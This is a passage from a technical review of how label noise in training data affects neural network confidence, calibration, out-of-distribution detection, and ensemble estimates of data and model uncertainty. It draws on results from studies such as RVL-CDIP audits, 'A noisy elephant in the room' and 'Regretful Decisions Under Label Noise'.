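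The average probability of "animal" is the same in both columns. The noise lowers the ideal learner's confidence about every cat, while it makes the other network confidently wrong about some of them. A network that moves from the first column to the second during training passes through a signed gap of zero. It may then appear well calibrated only because memorising wrong labels has raised its confidence and lowered its accuracy until they match.

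Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) had described the same pattern a year earlier in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*. They trained a 110-layer network on half of a corrupted CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other half. With 70% symmetric noise, for each true class, the shares of test images that the network assigned to the ten classes closely matched the transition matrix. Random shifts and flips of the images made the training labels harder to memorise, so the network had fitted only 58% of them. The effect therefore doesn't require complete memorisation.

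If predictions and test labels follow the same matrix independently, they agree when both are right or when both contain the same error. Measured accuracy on equally noisy test labels is then

(1 − e)² + e²/(N − 1)

This is 64% with ten classes and 20% noise. A classifier that always predicts the true class would score 80% on the same labels.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for two classes. The result covers the smallest network with weights of 0 or 1 that fits every noisy label, and a network picked at random from all those that fit. If there is enough data and the noise is independent of the input, the error rate on clean labels is close to the noise rate, so 20% wrong training labels produce about 20% mistakes. The theorem does not cover networks trained in the usual way, but it shows that the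 pattern does not depend on a particular training algorithm.

These results offer a rough test of how far memorisation has gone. If Khan and Misri's classifier had repeated wrong labels as often as they occurred in the training data, its accuracy at 40% symmetric noise would have been about 54%, but it was 78.1%. With the same rate of repetition, accuracy on the noisy half of Zhao and colleagues' classes would also have been about 54%, assuming the halves were equally difficult, but it was 68.9%. Both networks were therefore closer to the ideal learner than to a network that has memorised its labels, which explains why both were under-confident. The test is rough because a network can fit a wrong label without repeating it on new inputs. Khan and Misri did not check how many of the corrupted labels their classifier had fitted.

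### Wrong labels that agree with each other

Even without memorisation, wrong labels lower confidence only if they conflict with other labels on similar inputs. Khan and Misri's confusable pairs produced such conflicts. When the program mislabelled a text, it always replaced a given option with the same other option, but it chose which texts to mislabel at random, so similar texts still had different labels. If annotators had always mislabelled one recognisable kind of text in the same way, those labels would have been consistent, and an ideal learner would have given the wrong answer with full confidence.

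Errors of this sort seem to be common in RVL-CDIP, a widely used set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven annotators inspected every page over about two years and found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages belonged to none of the 16 categories, and most of the rest belonged to a different category from the one they were given. The errors followed clear patterns. For example, 84% of the pages labelled "letter" that the team could assign to another category were memos.

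By the audit's counts, about one in eight true memos was labelled "letter". If the mislabelled memos were a random selection, an ideal learner's score for a clear memo would be at most about 0.88. If they had something in common, such as a letter-like layout, a network could learn to label memos with that feature "letter" and the rest "memo", with high confidence in both cases. Larson and Leach believe something like this happened, because the original dataset never defined its categories and the same mistakes occur in the training and test pages.

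The dataset contains 494 placeholder pages, each with a notice that an image is not available online. These pages belong in none of the categories, but 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholder pages in the test set, including the 11 that had other labels.

Larson and Leach also applied *confident learning* to the whole test set, which estimates how many labels are wrong by finding those that a model's probabilities strongly contradict. Human reviewers had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of 11 models supplied the probabilities, and it flagged only 10% to 23% of the pages the reviewers had marked. The most accurate model produced the lowest figures.

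Confident learning missed so many of the pages with wrong or doubtful labels because the model usually predicted the label that the original annotators had chosen. Its prediction differed from the label on only 23% to 38% of these pages. Some of the matching predictions are defensible, since the count includes pages that fit two categories and pages that the reviewers could not decide on. But confident learning did little better on the pages with a clear correct category, where it found 11% to 26% of the errors.

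This is indirect evidence about confidence, because Larson and Leach do not report the average score on mislabelled pages. Memorisation may also have contributed, since 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Either way, testing against the original labels cannot expose the problem, because if a model confidently calls a memo a letter and the test label is also "letter", the answer counts as correct and makes the model look better calibrated. A small fall in confidence is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has few wrong labels. For RVL-CDIP, an estimate based on the models' probabilities would have been between a sixth and a half of the error rate the reviewers found.

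## Whether trained networks still separate right from wrong answers

Mean confidence can fall whether or not right answers still score higher than wrong ones. Under symmetric noise, an ideal learner still ranks its answers by confidence in the same order. A trained network may not, especially once it has memorised wrong labels and repeats them confidently on new inputs. Few studies test this directly, because most studies of noisy labels measure only accuracy.

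### Direct measurements

The largest measurement comes from Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained three kinds of image network on 22 sets of labels, with three random seeds each. They saved every network at two points in training, which gave 396 classifiers. Four of the label sets were clean, and the other 18 had 9% to 40% of their labels wrong. Twelve of those contained synthetic errors and six contained real ones, taken from CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N and Clothing1M, a collection of shop photographs labelled automatically from the text around them. Validation and test labels were always clean. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues computed 20 scores for each classifier, including the largest probability and the energy.

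*A noisy elephant in the room* is mainly about unfamiliar images, so it reports the AUROC between correct and incorrect answers only in its supplement, as box plots without numerical values. Most of the 20 scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and label noise widened the difference. Since noise made unfamiliar images harder to detect, the AUROC for right and wrong answers must have fallen by less, if it fell at all. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how large any drop was. The classifiers also made different mistakes, which can change AUROC even if the scores rank answers no better or worse.

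Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, studied label errors that come with a visible clue. They smudged a tenth of the 5,000 training images in STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and gave the smudged images random labels. They also smudged a tenth of the test images. An ideal learner would give each class a probability of about 0.10 on a smudged image and keep its usual scores on the rest, so most of the new mistakes should fall at the bottom of the confidence ranking.

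Test accuracy fell from over 82% to just under 75%. This is about what we would expect if accuracy dropped to chance (10%) on the smudged images and stayed at 82% on the others, since 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 10 is about 75. Thulasidasan and colleagues also trained a network with an extra output that let it abstain on difficult training examples in exchange for a penalty. At its best point in training, this network abstained on most of the smudged test images and very few others. Its risk-coverage curve was still close to that of the ordinary network, which suggests that the ordinary network already gave smudged images low scores.

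An ordinary network trained without the images on which the first network had abstained gave a better curve, but its accuracy also rose, which improves the curve by itself. In a harder version of the experiment, every training image of a monkey had a random label. The abstaining network then abstained on about 80% of the test monkeys and had a small but consistent advantage over the ordinary one.

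Khan and Misri trained a text classifier with 40% symmetric noise. It got 127 of the 1,065 test items wrong that the clean model had got right, and 34 right that the clean model had got wrong, so more than half of its 233 mistakes were new. The correct answers lost first were those on which the clean model had been least confident. If the noisy model also gives these items low scores, its AUROC could rise for that reason alone.

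Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robust Uncertainty Estimation in the Presence of Noisy Labels* that the quality of uncertainty estimates dropped sharply when training labels were noisy. On some datasets the estimates became "completely absurd", although accuracy hardly changed. It is less clear how far this applies to telling right answers from wrong ones, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe the same study as finding a decline in the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

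*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports lower accuracy-coverage curves for CIFAR-10N images on which annotators disagreed more. The network had already been trained, and only the choice of test images varied. The experiment therefore shows that images which confuse annotators are also hard for a network, but it does not measure the effect of training on the annotators' mistakes. Finding out how much AUROC falls at 20% label noise would still require the standard test.

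### Inputs from classes the network never saw

A classifier in use also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as a handwritten digit given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. The softmax probabilities still add up to one, so the network assigns the input to one of its classes.

A network that calls a blurred cat a dog is wrong, but an answer for an image that blurred might have had a 50% chance of being right. Any answer it gives for a handwritten digit is wrong, because the digit belongs to none of its classes. A good confidence score therefore ranks correct answers highest, unfamiliar inputs lowest, and most mistakes on known classes in between.

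Training doesn't ensure that known inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones. The training set has no labels for unfamiliar inputs, so the formula for the expected fall in confidence doesn't apply to them. Their scores depend on how the network generalises. Symmetric noise pulls the scores of known inputs down towards 1/N, which may bring them closer to the scores of unfamiliar ones.

An overlap in scores between known-class mistakes and unfamiliar inputs matters if the two need different treatment. When a classifier confuses two diseases it was trained on, a second reading of the scan may be enough, but a disease missing from its list may call for a new test and eventually a new class. If the scores overlap, a hospital can't route the two kinds of case separately, or tell from a sudden increase in low scores whether scans have become harder to read or a new disease has appeared. The overlap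 is harmless if every low-scoring case goes to the same reviewer, because both kinds deserve a check. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether a detector should let known-class mistakes through.

The overlap also affects the usual measure of OOD detection, the AUROC between all known test inputs and unfamiliar ones. With A as accuracy, this is a weighted average:

AUROC (known vs unfamiliar) = A × AUROC (correct vs unfamiliar) + (1 − A) × AUROC (incorrect vs unfamiliar)

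If the two values on the right are 0.90 and 0.50, the result is 0.88 at 95% accuracy and 0.80 at 75% accuracy. Label noise that lowered accuracy by 20 points would therefore seem to damage OOD detection, even if the scores for correct answers, mistakes and unfamiliar inputs were distributed exactly as before.

### Twenty scores on noisy classifiers

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues were the first to study systematically how noisy training labels affect out-of-distribution detection. They tested each classifier on seven kinds of unfamiliar image, including digits, house numbers, satellite photographs and food. When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC for distinguishing known from unfamiliar images fell by more than 5%.

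The scores that held up best don't rely on the class probabilities alone. Most of them measure how far an image lies from the training data in the network's *features*, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. KNN, for example, uses the distance to the nearest training images. GRAM looks at how features vary together in several layers, and checks whether the pattern falls within the range it has seen for each class. The table gives AUROC between known and unfamiliar images in per cent, with clean labels first and real label errors second:

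| Score | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 91.3 → 82.5 | 79.9 → 70.9 | 77.6 → 66.0 |
| Energy | 91.3 → 83.0 | 81.4 → 73.7 | 85.2 → 76.3 |
| KNN | 93.6 → 86.3 | 83.3 → 75.7 | 85.3 → 85.5 |
| GRAM | 94.5 → 88.6 | 82.9 → 76.3 | 91.0 → 89.1 |

These are the best results for each score and label set across all architectures, seeds and stopping points, so a typical user would do worse. GRAM is especially sensitive to the architecture. It worked well with a ResNet18 but often did worse than chance with the other two architectures.

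Most scores barely separated misclassified images of known classes from unfamiliar images. For the largest probability, the median AUROC between these two groups was about 0.5, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. GRAM, VIM and two versions of a distance score called MDS had medians of at least 0.6, and no other score had a median above 0.55. This explains why OOD detection by the largest probability tends to get worse as accuracy falls, because a less accurate classifier misclassifies more known images, and these score much like unfamiliar ones.

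According to the supplement, GRAM and the two MDS scores were better at detecting unfamiliar images than mistakes. Sixteen other scores were better at detecting mistakes, and VIM showed no clear difference. A system that has to recognise both may therefore need two scores, such as the largest probability for likely mistakes and a feature distance for unfamiliar inputs.

The type of noise mattered as well as the rate. For every set of real errors, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made two synthetic versions with the same noise rate. One was symmetric, and the other matched how often annotators confused each pair of classes, but with the mislabelled images picked at random. All three versions led to similar accuracy, but out-of-distribution detection generally suffered most from symmetric noise and least from real errors.

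They suggest that when errors are spread at random, a network can't learn which images should get lower scores, so it lowers the scores of all known images, with little variation. Human errors are concentrated in certain classes and images, so the network can still give the rest high scores. Symmetric noise does the least harm to the ranking of known inputs, but it was usually the most harmful here. Both results can hold because noise can preserve the order of the known inputs while moving all their scores closer to those of unfamiliar inputs.

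Stopping training early improved almost all of the scores, but pre-training did not solve the problem. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them to recognise half of the species in a set of bird photographs, or half of the models in a set of aircraft photographs. The other half served as unfamiliar classes. As symmetric noise increased, the AUROC for separating known from unfamiliar images moved towards 0.5, and so did the AUROC for separating mistakes from unfamiliar images.

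### High accuracy without good separation

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used ordinary training. Methods designed for noisy labels often select examples whose labels look trustworthy or replace doubtful labels, which may change the scores differently. Mao, Zhou and colleagues tested seven such methods in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained a network with each method, froze it, and used its energy score to separate known images from unfamiliar ones, which they had not used for training or tuning.

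The table shows their results, as percentages, for CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. "Near" images come from CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but different classes. "Far" images come from five less similar sets, including digits and textures.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
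| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |
| L2B | 58.4 | 68.4 | 60.3 |

Apart from L2B, the methods are within five points of each other in accuracy, but their AUROC on near images ranges from 47.8 to 77.4. That range is due to RRL, since the other five are within two points of each other. The far images are better evidence that methods with similar accuracy can differ in AUROC. Even without RRL, their AUROC there ranges from 60.4 to 76.1, and the most accurate method has one of the lower values.

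These results show that accuracy is a poor guide to OOD detection, but they don't show that label noise caused the differences. RRL was 95.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, but even there its AUROC on near-OOD images was only 54.2, so its training method may be at fault. On CIFAR-100, ProMix did worse on far-OOD images with 20% noise (51.9) than with 50%. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

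Mao and colleagues test the effect of noise more directly by comparing clean and noisy training. For DivideMix, the AUROC between known-class mistakes and unfamiliar images fell from about 71% to about 50%, or chance level, even though the network made fewer mistakes. They call this overlap *uncertainty collapse*. Part of the fall may be because the images that the network still got wrong were unusually hard. Noise is also unlikely to be the only cause of such overlap, since Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found values near 50% for both accurate and inaccurate classifiers.

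Mao and colleagues trace the collapse to low-confidence mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% symmetric noise, the AUROC between mistakes and far images was about 0.5 for mistakes below the median confidence and about 0.9 for those above it. Confident mistakes are easy to tell from unfamiliar images because they look like correct answers. A training method could therefore raise the AUROC between mistakes and unfamiliar images by making the classifier's mistakes more confident, which would make them harder to tell from correct answers.

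This breakdown may not explain the results in the table above. For CIFAR-100 at 50% noise, the group sizes imply an accuracy of only 32%, far lower than that of any of the seven methods in the main comparison.

The results on real label errors are mixed. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, RRL had both the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest AUROC on far images (97.7%). On Animal-10N, ProMix had the highest accuracy (84.1%), but UNICON had the highest AUROC (87.2%) with an accuracy of only 71.7%. The CIFAR-10N results need checking because five of the six methods each have the same AUROC, to the last digit, on two label sets with different noise rates. Their accuracies differ between the two sets, and separate training runs would be unlikely to produce identical AUROCs.

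Mao and colleagues also tried to reduce the overlap with *virtual margin regularisation*. During training, this method creates artificial outliers in the network's feature space, near the boundaries between classes or in regions where trusted examples are rare. An extra term in the loss pushes the energies of these outliers away from those of trusted examples. The score is still calculated the same way at test time.

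Adding the repair to PSSCL raised AUROC on far images by 2.4 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise, and by 9.7 points, from 84.0% to 93.7%, on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. Accuracy also rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points in these tests, too little to explain most of the AUROC gain. Mao and colleagues call the repair partial because near images improved less consistently than far ones. AUROC here measures how well the network separates known images from unfamiliar ones, so the gains don't show that it became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

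### Which groups each study compares

All of these studies use the word "separation" or report an AUROC, but they compare different groups:

| Groups compared | What the comparison is for | Evidence after training on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect answers | Deciding which answers to check | *A noisy elephant in the room* (supplement, box plots only); Thulasidasan and colleagues (risk-coverage curves) |
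| Known and unfamiliar inputs | Detecting new classes | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues; Mao and colleagues |
| Known-class mistakes and unfamiliar inputs | Telling hard cases from new ones | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues; Mao and colleagues |
| Right and wrong training labels | Cleaning a dataset | Li and colleagues |

Success at finding wrong training labels doesn't guarantee success at spotting wrong predictions. On CIFAR-100N, Li and colleagues' method detected wrong training labels with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, even in networks that reproduced 99% to 100% of those labels. Such networks could still make confident mistakes on new images.

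In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat a simple softmax score at finding misclassified images, and better calibration or detection of unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images did not necessarily help. A hospital that wants to know which diagnoses to check should therefore choose a score by its AUROC for separating right from wrong diagnoses on the hospital's own scans, using carefully checked labels, rather than by its success with unfamiliar images.

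## Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

A score of 0.80 from a single network could come from either of two kinds of uncertainty. A fifth of the labels on similar images may name another class (data uncertainty), or the network may have been trained on too few similar images to score this one reliably (model uncertainty). Training several networks for the same task can help to tell the two apart. If they all give 0.80, this suggests that the labels are mixed. Scores that vary between networks, such as 1.00 from some and 0.60 from others, suggest model uncertainty, because the training data did not determine the score.

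Two common methods produce several predictions for one input. A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks, usually five to ten, that start from different random weights and train separately. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes each pass of the same input give a slightly different prediction. Both methods average the individual probabilities to get the final prediction.

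### Splitting the entropy

Let p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ be the M predictions for an input and p̄ their average. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the usual way of splitting the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + (1/M) Σ KL(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖p̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy, is the doubt that the networks express individually, and it serves as the estimate of data uncertainty. The second term measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average. This *disagreement*, also called mutual information, serves as the estimate of model uncertainty. Here are three cases with two networks and two classes:

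| Probability of "cat" from each network | Average | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.00 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first two cases have the same confidence and the same total, and differ only in the split. The third has the highest disagreement possible for two networks. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that with M networks the disagreement term can be at most log M, which is 0.69 for two networks and 1.61 for five.

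Low disagreement does not prove that the networks are right, because they may all make the same mistake. Wimmer and colleagues also object that the disagreement term measures conflict rather than ignorance. If the predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, disagreement is only 28% of its maximum. It reaches the maximum when half of the networks give one class a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0.

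### Averaging networks that have memorised wrong labels

A network that has memorised wrong labels can be confidently wrong about new images, and averaging the predictions of several networks can correct this. Suppose that 20% of the cats in a training set are labelled "dog", and ten networks memorise these labels. Each network then classifies new cats with a confidence near 1 but an accuracy of 80%, calling the rest "dog". If the networks make their mistakes independently, about eight of the ten answer "cat", so the ensemble's confidence drops to about 0.80, the ideal learner's value. Its accuracy rises to about 98%, because most of the networks are rarely wrong about the same cat.

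In this example, the entropy split misattributes the uncertainty. Every network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the average entropy is close to zero, and almost all of the uncertainty appears as disagreement between networks even though it comes from label noise.

The ten networks' mistakes may not be independent, since they all train on the same wrong labels. If every network copies the label of the same mislabelled training image because it most resembles the new cat, they all make the same mistake and averaging does not correct it. Training each network on a different random sample of the data would make their mistakes less alike.

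Averaging also lowers confidence when the networks are not overconfident. The largest probability in an average cannot exceed the average of the networks' largest probabilities, so an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If early stopping has already made the members under-confident, averaging can make the problem worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) reports an extreme case without added label noise, in which an ensemble of ten networks identified types of bone marrow cell with 99% accuracy but had a mean confidence of only 75%.

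### What label noise should do to each part

With unlimited data, label noise should affect only the first term, data uncertainty. For an image that nobody could mistake in a ten-class task, 20% symmetric noise changes the ideal learner's probabilities to 0.80 for the true class and 0.022 for each of the others, raising its entropy from 0 to 0.94. Every ideal learner arrives at the same probabilities, so there is no disagreement. Label noise is therefore usually expected to raise data uncertainty and leave model uncertainty roughly level.

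With limited data, the second half of this expectation depends on how one measures disagreement. Consider a learner that estimates a probability by counting labels among n similar examples. With two classes, the variance of its estimate is q(1 − q)/n, where q is the share of examples with a given label. If 20% noise lowers q from 0.95 to 0.77 and n is 100, the standard deviation of the estimate almost doubles, from 0.022 to 0.042. But the entropy-based term hardly changes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) derives an approximation in which this term is about the variance divided by 2q(1 − q). That equals 1/(2n), or 0.005, in both cases. Inputs with a clean probability of exactly 1 are an exception, because their counts never vary without noise, so the first wrong labels raise disagreement above zero. This counting example is only a rough guide to ensembles, whose members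 usually share one dataset.

Wimmer and colleagues give another reason to expect some rise in disagreement. Noise makes the boundaries between classes more complex, so the problem is harder for a learner of fixed size, and its solution may reasonably be less certain. In their own test, they changed between 1% and 75% of the labels in a simple task with two input features and four classes. Average entropy rose with the noise for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and for an ensemble of ten small networks. But disagreement rose only slightly in the forest and stayed very low in the networks.

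At very high noise rates, disagreement between the networks has to be low because total entropy has a maximum. With ten classes, that maximum is log 10, or 2.30. At 80% symmetric noise, the correct average entropy for an image whose true class is clear is 2.26, which leaves at most 0.04 for disagreement, even if the networks have learned very little.

### How far model uncertainty leaks

Aldomà and colleagues found that in an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the networks also tended to disagree more on images with higher average entropy. Some images may be both ambiguous and unlike the training data, so this correlation alone does not show that the ensemble has failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. To test whether one kind affects the estimate of the other, an experimenter has to change the cause of one and hold the cause of the other fixed.

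De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10 percentage points, on two image datasets, a small table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. They compared four ways of getting several predictions: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect (which sets random weights to zero) and Flipout (which adds random changes to the weights).

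They also compared the entropy split with another way of splitting the uncertainty, called Gaussian logits, in which the network outputs a mean and a variance for every logit. The average variance represents data uncertainty, and the spread of the means across predictions represents model uncertainty.

For each combination, they calculated the correlation between each kind of uncertainty and the error rate as the noise increased. Ideally it would be 1 for data uncertainty and 0 for model uncertainty. The table averages the correlations over the four datasets, ignoring the sign for model uncertainty:

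| Method | Data uncertainty, entropy split | Model uncertainty, entropy split | Model uncertainty, Gaussian logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| DropConnect | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Flipout | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

Data uncertainty followed the label noise closely, as expected. With Gaussian logits, model uncertainty followed it almost as closely, so that method did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy split did better, but its results varied between datasets. For deep ensembles, the correlation between model uncertainty and the error rate was 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on the brain recordings.

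A correlation shows whether disagreement changes with the error rate, but not by how much. If disagreement rose only from 0.010 to 0.011 but correlated perfectly with the error rate, that would count as complete leakage. A correlation can also be low because disagreement rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10, disagreement under the entropy split stayed fairly stable and then dropped at 100% noise, as we would expect given the limit on total entropy.

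The best result came from three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, where the correlation between model uncertainty and the error rate was only 0.015. This figure comes from a single run with four noise rates between 0% and 75%. Even these networks failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when de Jong and colleagues reduced the amount of training data. Data uncertainty should have stayed constant, but the absolute value of its correlation with the error rate was 0.95. In their CIFAR-10 ensemble this correlation was −0.90, so training on fewer images lowered the estimated data uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues' network fits the same pattern, since it became over-confident about classes with few training images.

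Pretraining seems to make leakage worse. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights. The networks disagreed very little, but their disagreement had a correlation of 0.985 with the error rate under label noise. (In the paper's text, this figure is for the leak in the other direction, but the labels in its table fit the other results better. Both correlations exceed 0.9.) These networks also differed in architecture and number from the ones trained from scratch, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

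Toure and Stephens found a similar contrast. They used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight and draw new values for every pass, and replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random. They divided the percentage change in disagreement by the percentage change in average entropy, ignoring the sign. When they trained the whole network on CIFAR-10, this ratio never exceeded 0.04. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian part on top, the ratio was 1.83 at 10% noise and 0.74 at 50%.

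The low ratios are less reassuring if average entropy starts close to zero. If entropy rose tenfold, disagreement could still change by 36% at a ratio of 0.04. The high ratios matter in practice because someone who saw model uncertainty rise in a fine-tuned network might respond by collecting more examples from the same annotators, which would not remove the noise.

### Whether the shift stays in the affected classes

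The experiments so far spread the noise over every class and report one total, so they cannot show whether wrong labels in one class affect another. Toure and Stephens provide a way to look at classes separately. They approximate disagreement by a sum with one term for each class:

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2p̄_k)

Suppose one network gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to "cat", "dog" and "frog", and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the variances are 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Dividing each variance by twice the average probability gives 0.008 for "cat", 0.017 for "dog" and 0 for "frog". The total is 0.025, which matches the exact disagreement to three decimal places. Without dividing by the average probability, disagreement about low-probability classes would have little effect on the total, because their variances cannot be large.

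Saran and colleagues tested whether label noise in two classes affects the others. They generated artificial DNA sequences, each containing the binding pattern of one of six proteins, and trained classifiers to name the protein. They swapped labels between two of the proteins, JUN and MEF2A, for 15%, 30% or 50% of the sequences in those classes, and left the other four classes correctly labelled. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of a class's probability across ten networks, or across 100 passes for the other two methods.

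The table shows how many times larger the typical score became, averaged separately over the two swapped classes and the four untouched ones. Each multiple is converted from the average change on a logarithmic scale over five runs.

| Method | 15% swapped, all sequences | 50% swapped, all sequences | 50% swapped, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 52 vs 3.7 | 74 vs 3.2 | 37 vs 1.4 |
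| Bayesian network | 45 vs 3.5 | 91 vs 9.2 | 39 vs 3.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 20 vs 4.9 | 28 vs 12 | 87 vs 1.3 |

The first two columns of results show a class's probability on every test sequence, including the many that belong to other classes. By this measure, the noise clearly affected the untouched classes too, and they became twelve times as uncertain in the ensemble. Saran and colleagues suggest that this is because all six classes rely on the same early layers. The last column uses only the sequences that the model assigned to that class, which is closer to what a user of the predictions would see. On these sequences, the ensemble's uncertainty changed almost only where labels had been altered, while the Bayesian network's uncertainty about untouched classes still rose nearly fourfold.

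Mean confidence also suggests that the effect was mostly confined to the swapped classes. With clean labels, the ensemble's mean confidence was 0.95. If it stayed there for the four untouched classes and fell to about 0.48 for the two swapped ones, as the transition matrix implies, the overall mean would be 0.79. The actual mean was 0.80 for both the ensemble and the Bayesian network, and 0.83 for the dropout network. Mean confidence for each class would be a stronger test, because a fall in one class could offset a rise in another in the overall mean.

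Model uncertainty rose sharply in the swapped classes, although it was expected to stay level. Part of the rise is due to the low baseline, since predictions on clean sequences hardly varied and even a moderate standard deviation is many times larger. But the entropy-based disagreement also rose sharply in these classes, which Saran and colleagues consider consistent with models that were fitting the noisy labels. High disagreement correctly identified the classes with wrong labels, but it was a misleading sign of too little data.

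This experiment also does not show that averaging corrects for memorised noise. The ensemble trained on 50% swapped labels was well calibrated, with a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.78. An ideal learner would also be well calibrated, because after a 50% swap the labels no longer distinguish JUN from MEF2A, and accuracy falls along with confidence. Saran and colleagues do not report the confidence of the individual networks, and they stopped training early, which would have limited memorisation. A proper test would compare the ensemble with its members after they had fitted every label.

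### Estimating who will get a wrong answer

An ordinary ensemble varies the networks and leaves the dataset as it is. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (2025), Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues vary the labels instead. Their method treats wrong labels as missing knowledge, and it estimates how likely a mistake is for each individual. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Use the assumed noise rates and the frequency of each class to calculate the probability that each recorded label is wrong.
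2. Draw a random set of label errors from these probabilities. Discard the draw if it contains over 10% more or fewer errors than expected.
3. Reverse those errors to get a plausible corrected dataset, and train a model on it.
4. Repeat the process many times. For each person, calculate how often a model's answer differs from the label in its own corrected dataset.

Nagaraj and colleagues call the result of the last step *ambiguity*. To see what the first step does, suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease and the records miss 20% of the cases. The records list 60% of all patients as healthy, and one in six of these is ill. Nobody can tell from the labels which ones are ill, so everyone listed as healthy is subject to what Nagaraj and colleagues call a "lottery of mistakes".

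Nagaraj and colleagues tested this on five medical datasets, changing 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. In a dataset for predicting patient deaths, with 40% of positive labels changed, a simple model that ignored the noise was wrong about 33.2% of patients. A training loss that corrects for the noise reduced this to 19.4%. With either model, though, checking the prediction against the recorded label gave the wrong answer about whether it was correct for 19.5% of patients. Better training could not have changed this figure, because with two classes the check is wrong exactly when the recorded label is wrong.

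Correction did change which kind of false impression was more common. In a lung cancer dataset with the same noise, 23.4% of the predictions that seemed correct were actually wrong when the model ignored the noise, and 11.3% when it corrected for it. (The paper defines these figures as shares of all predictions, but they match its other results only as shares of the predictions that seemed correct.)

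Ambiguity can also help decide which predictions to withhold. In a dataset on shock patients with 20% noise, Nagaraj and colleagues withheld 40% of the predictions. Choosing them by ambiguity rather than by the model's ordinary confidence lowered the error rate on the rest by 6.6%. But ambiguity had an advantage in this comparison, because calculating it also used a noisy label for each test patient.

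For new cases without a label, they instead count how many of the plausible models disagree with the main one. They tried this on 992 experiments looking for stretches of DNA that regulate genes. Skipping the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement gave a success rate 10.7% higher than skipping the 20% with the lowest ordinary confidence, although the recorded outcomes were noisy.

The method depends on knowing the noise rates, which generally cannot be determined from the training data alone. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest assuming a higher rate when in doubt. A higher rate doesn't help if the assumed pattern of errors is wrong. If annotators missed the disease mainly in young patients but the noise model used the same error rate for every age, most of the plausible datasets would still list too many young patients as healthy. The models trained on those datasets could then make the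 same mistakes.

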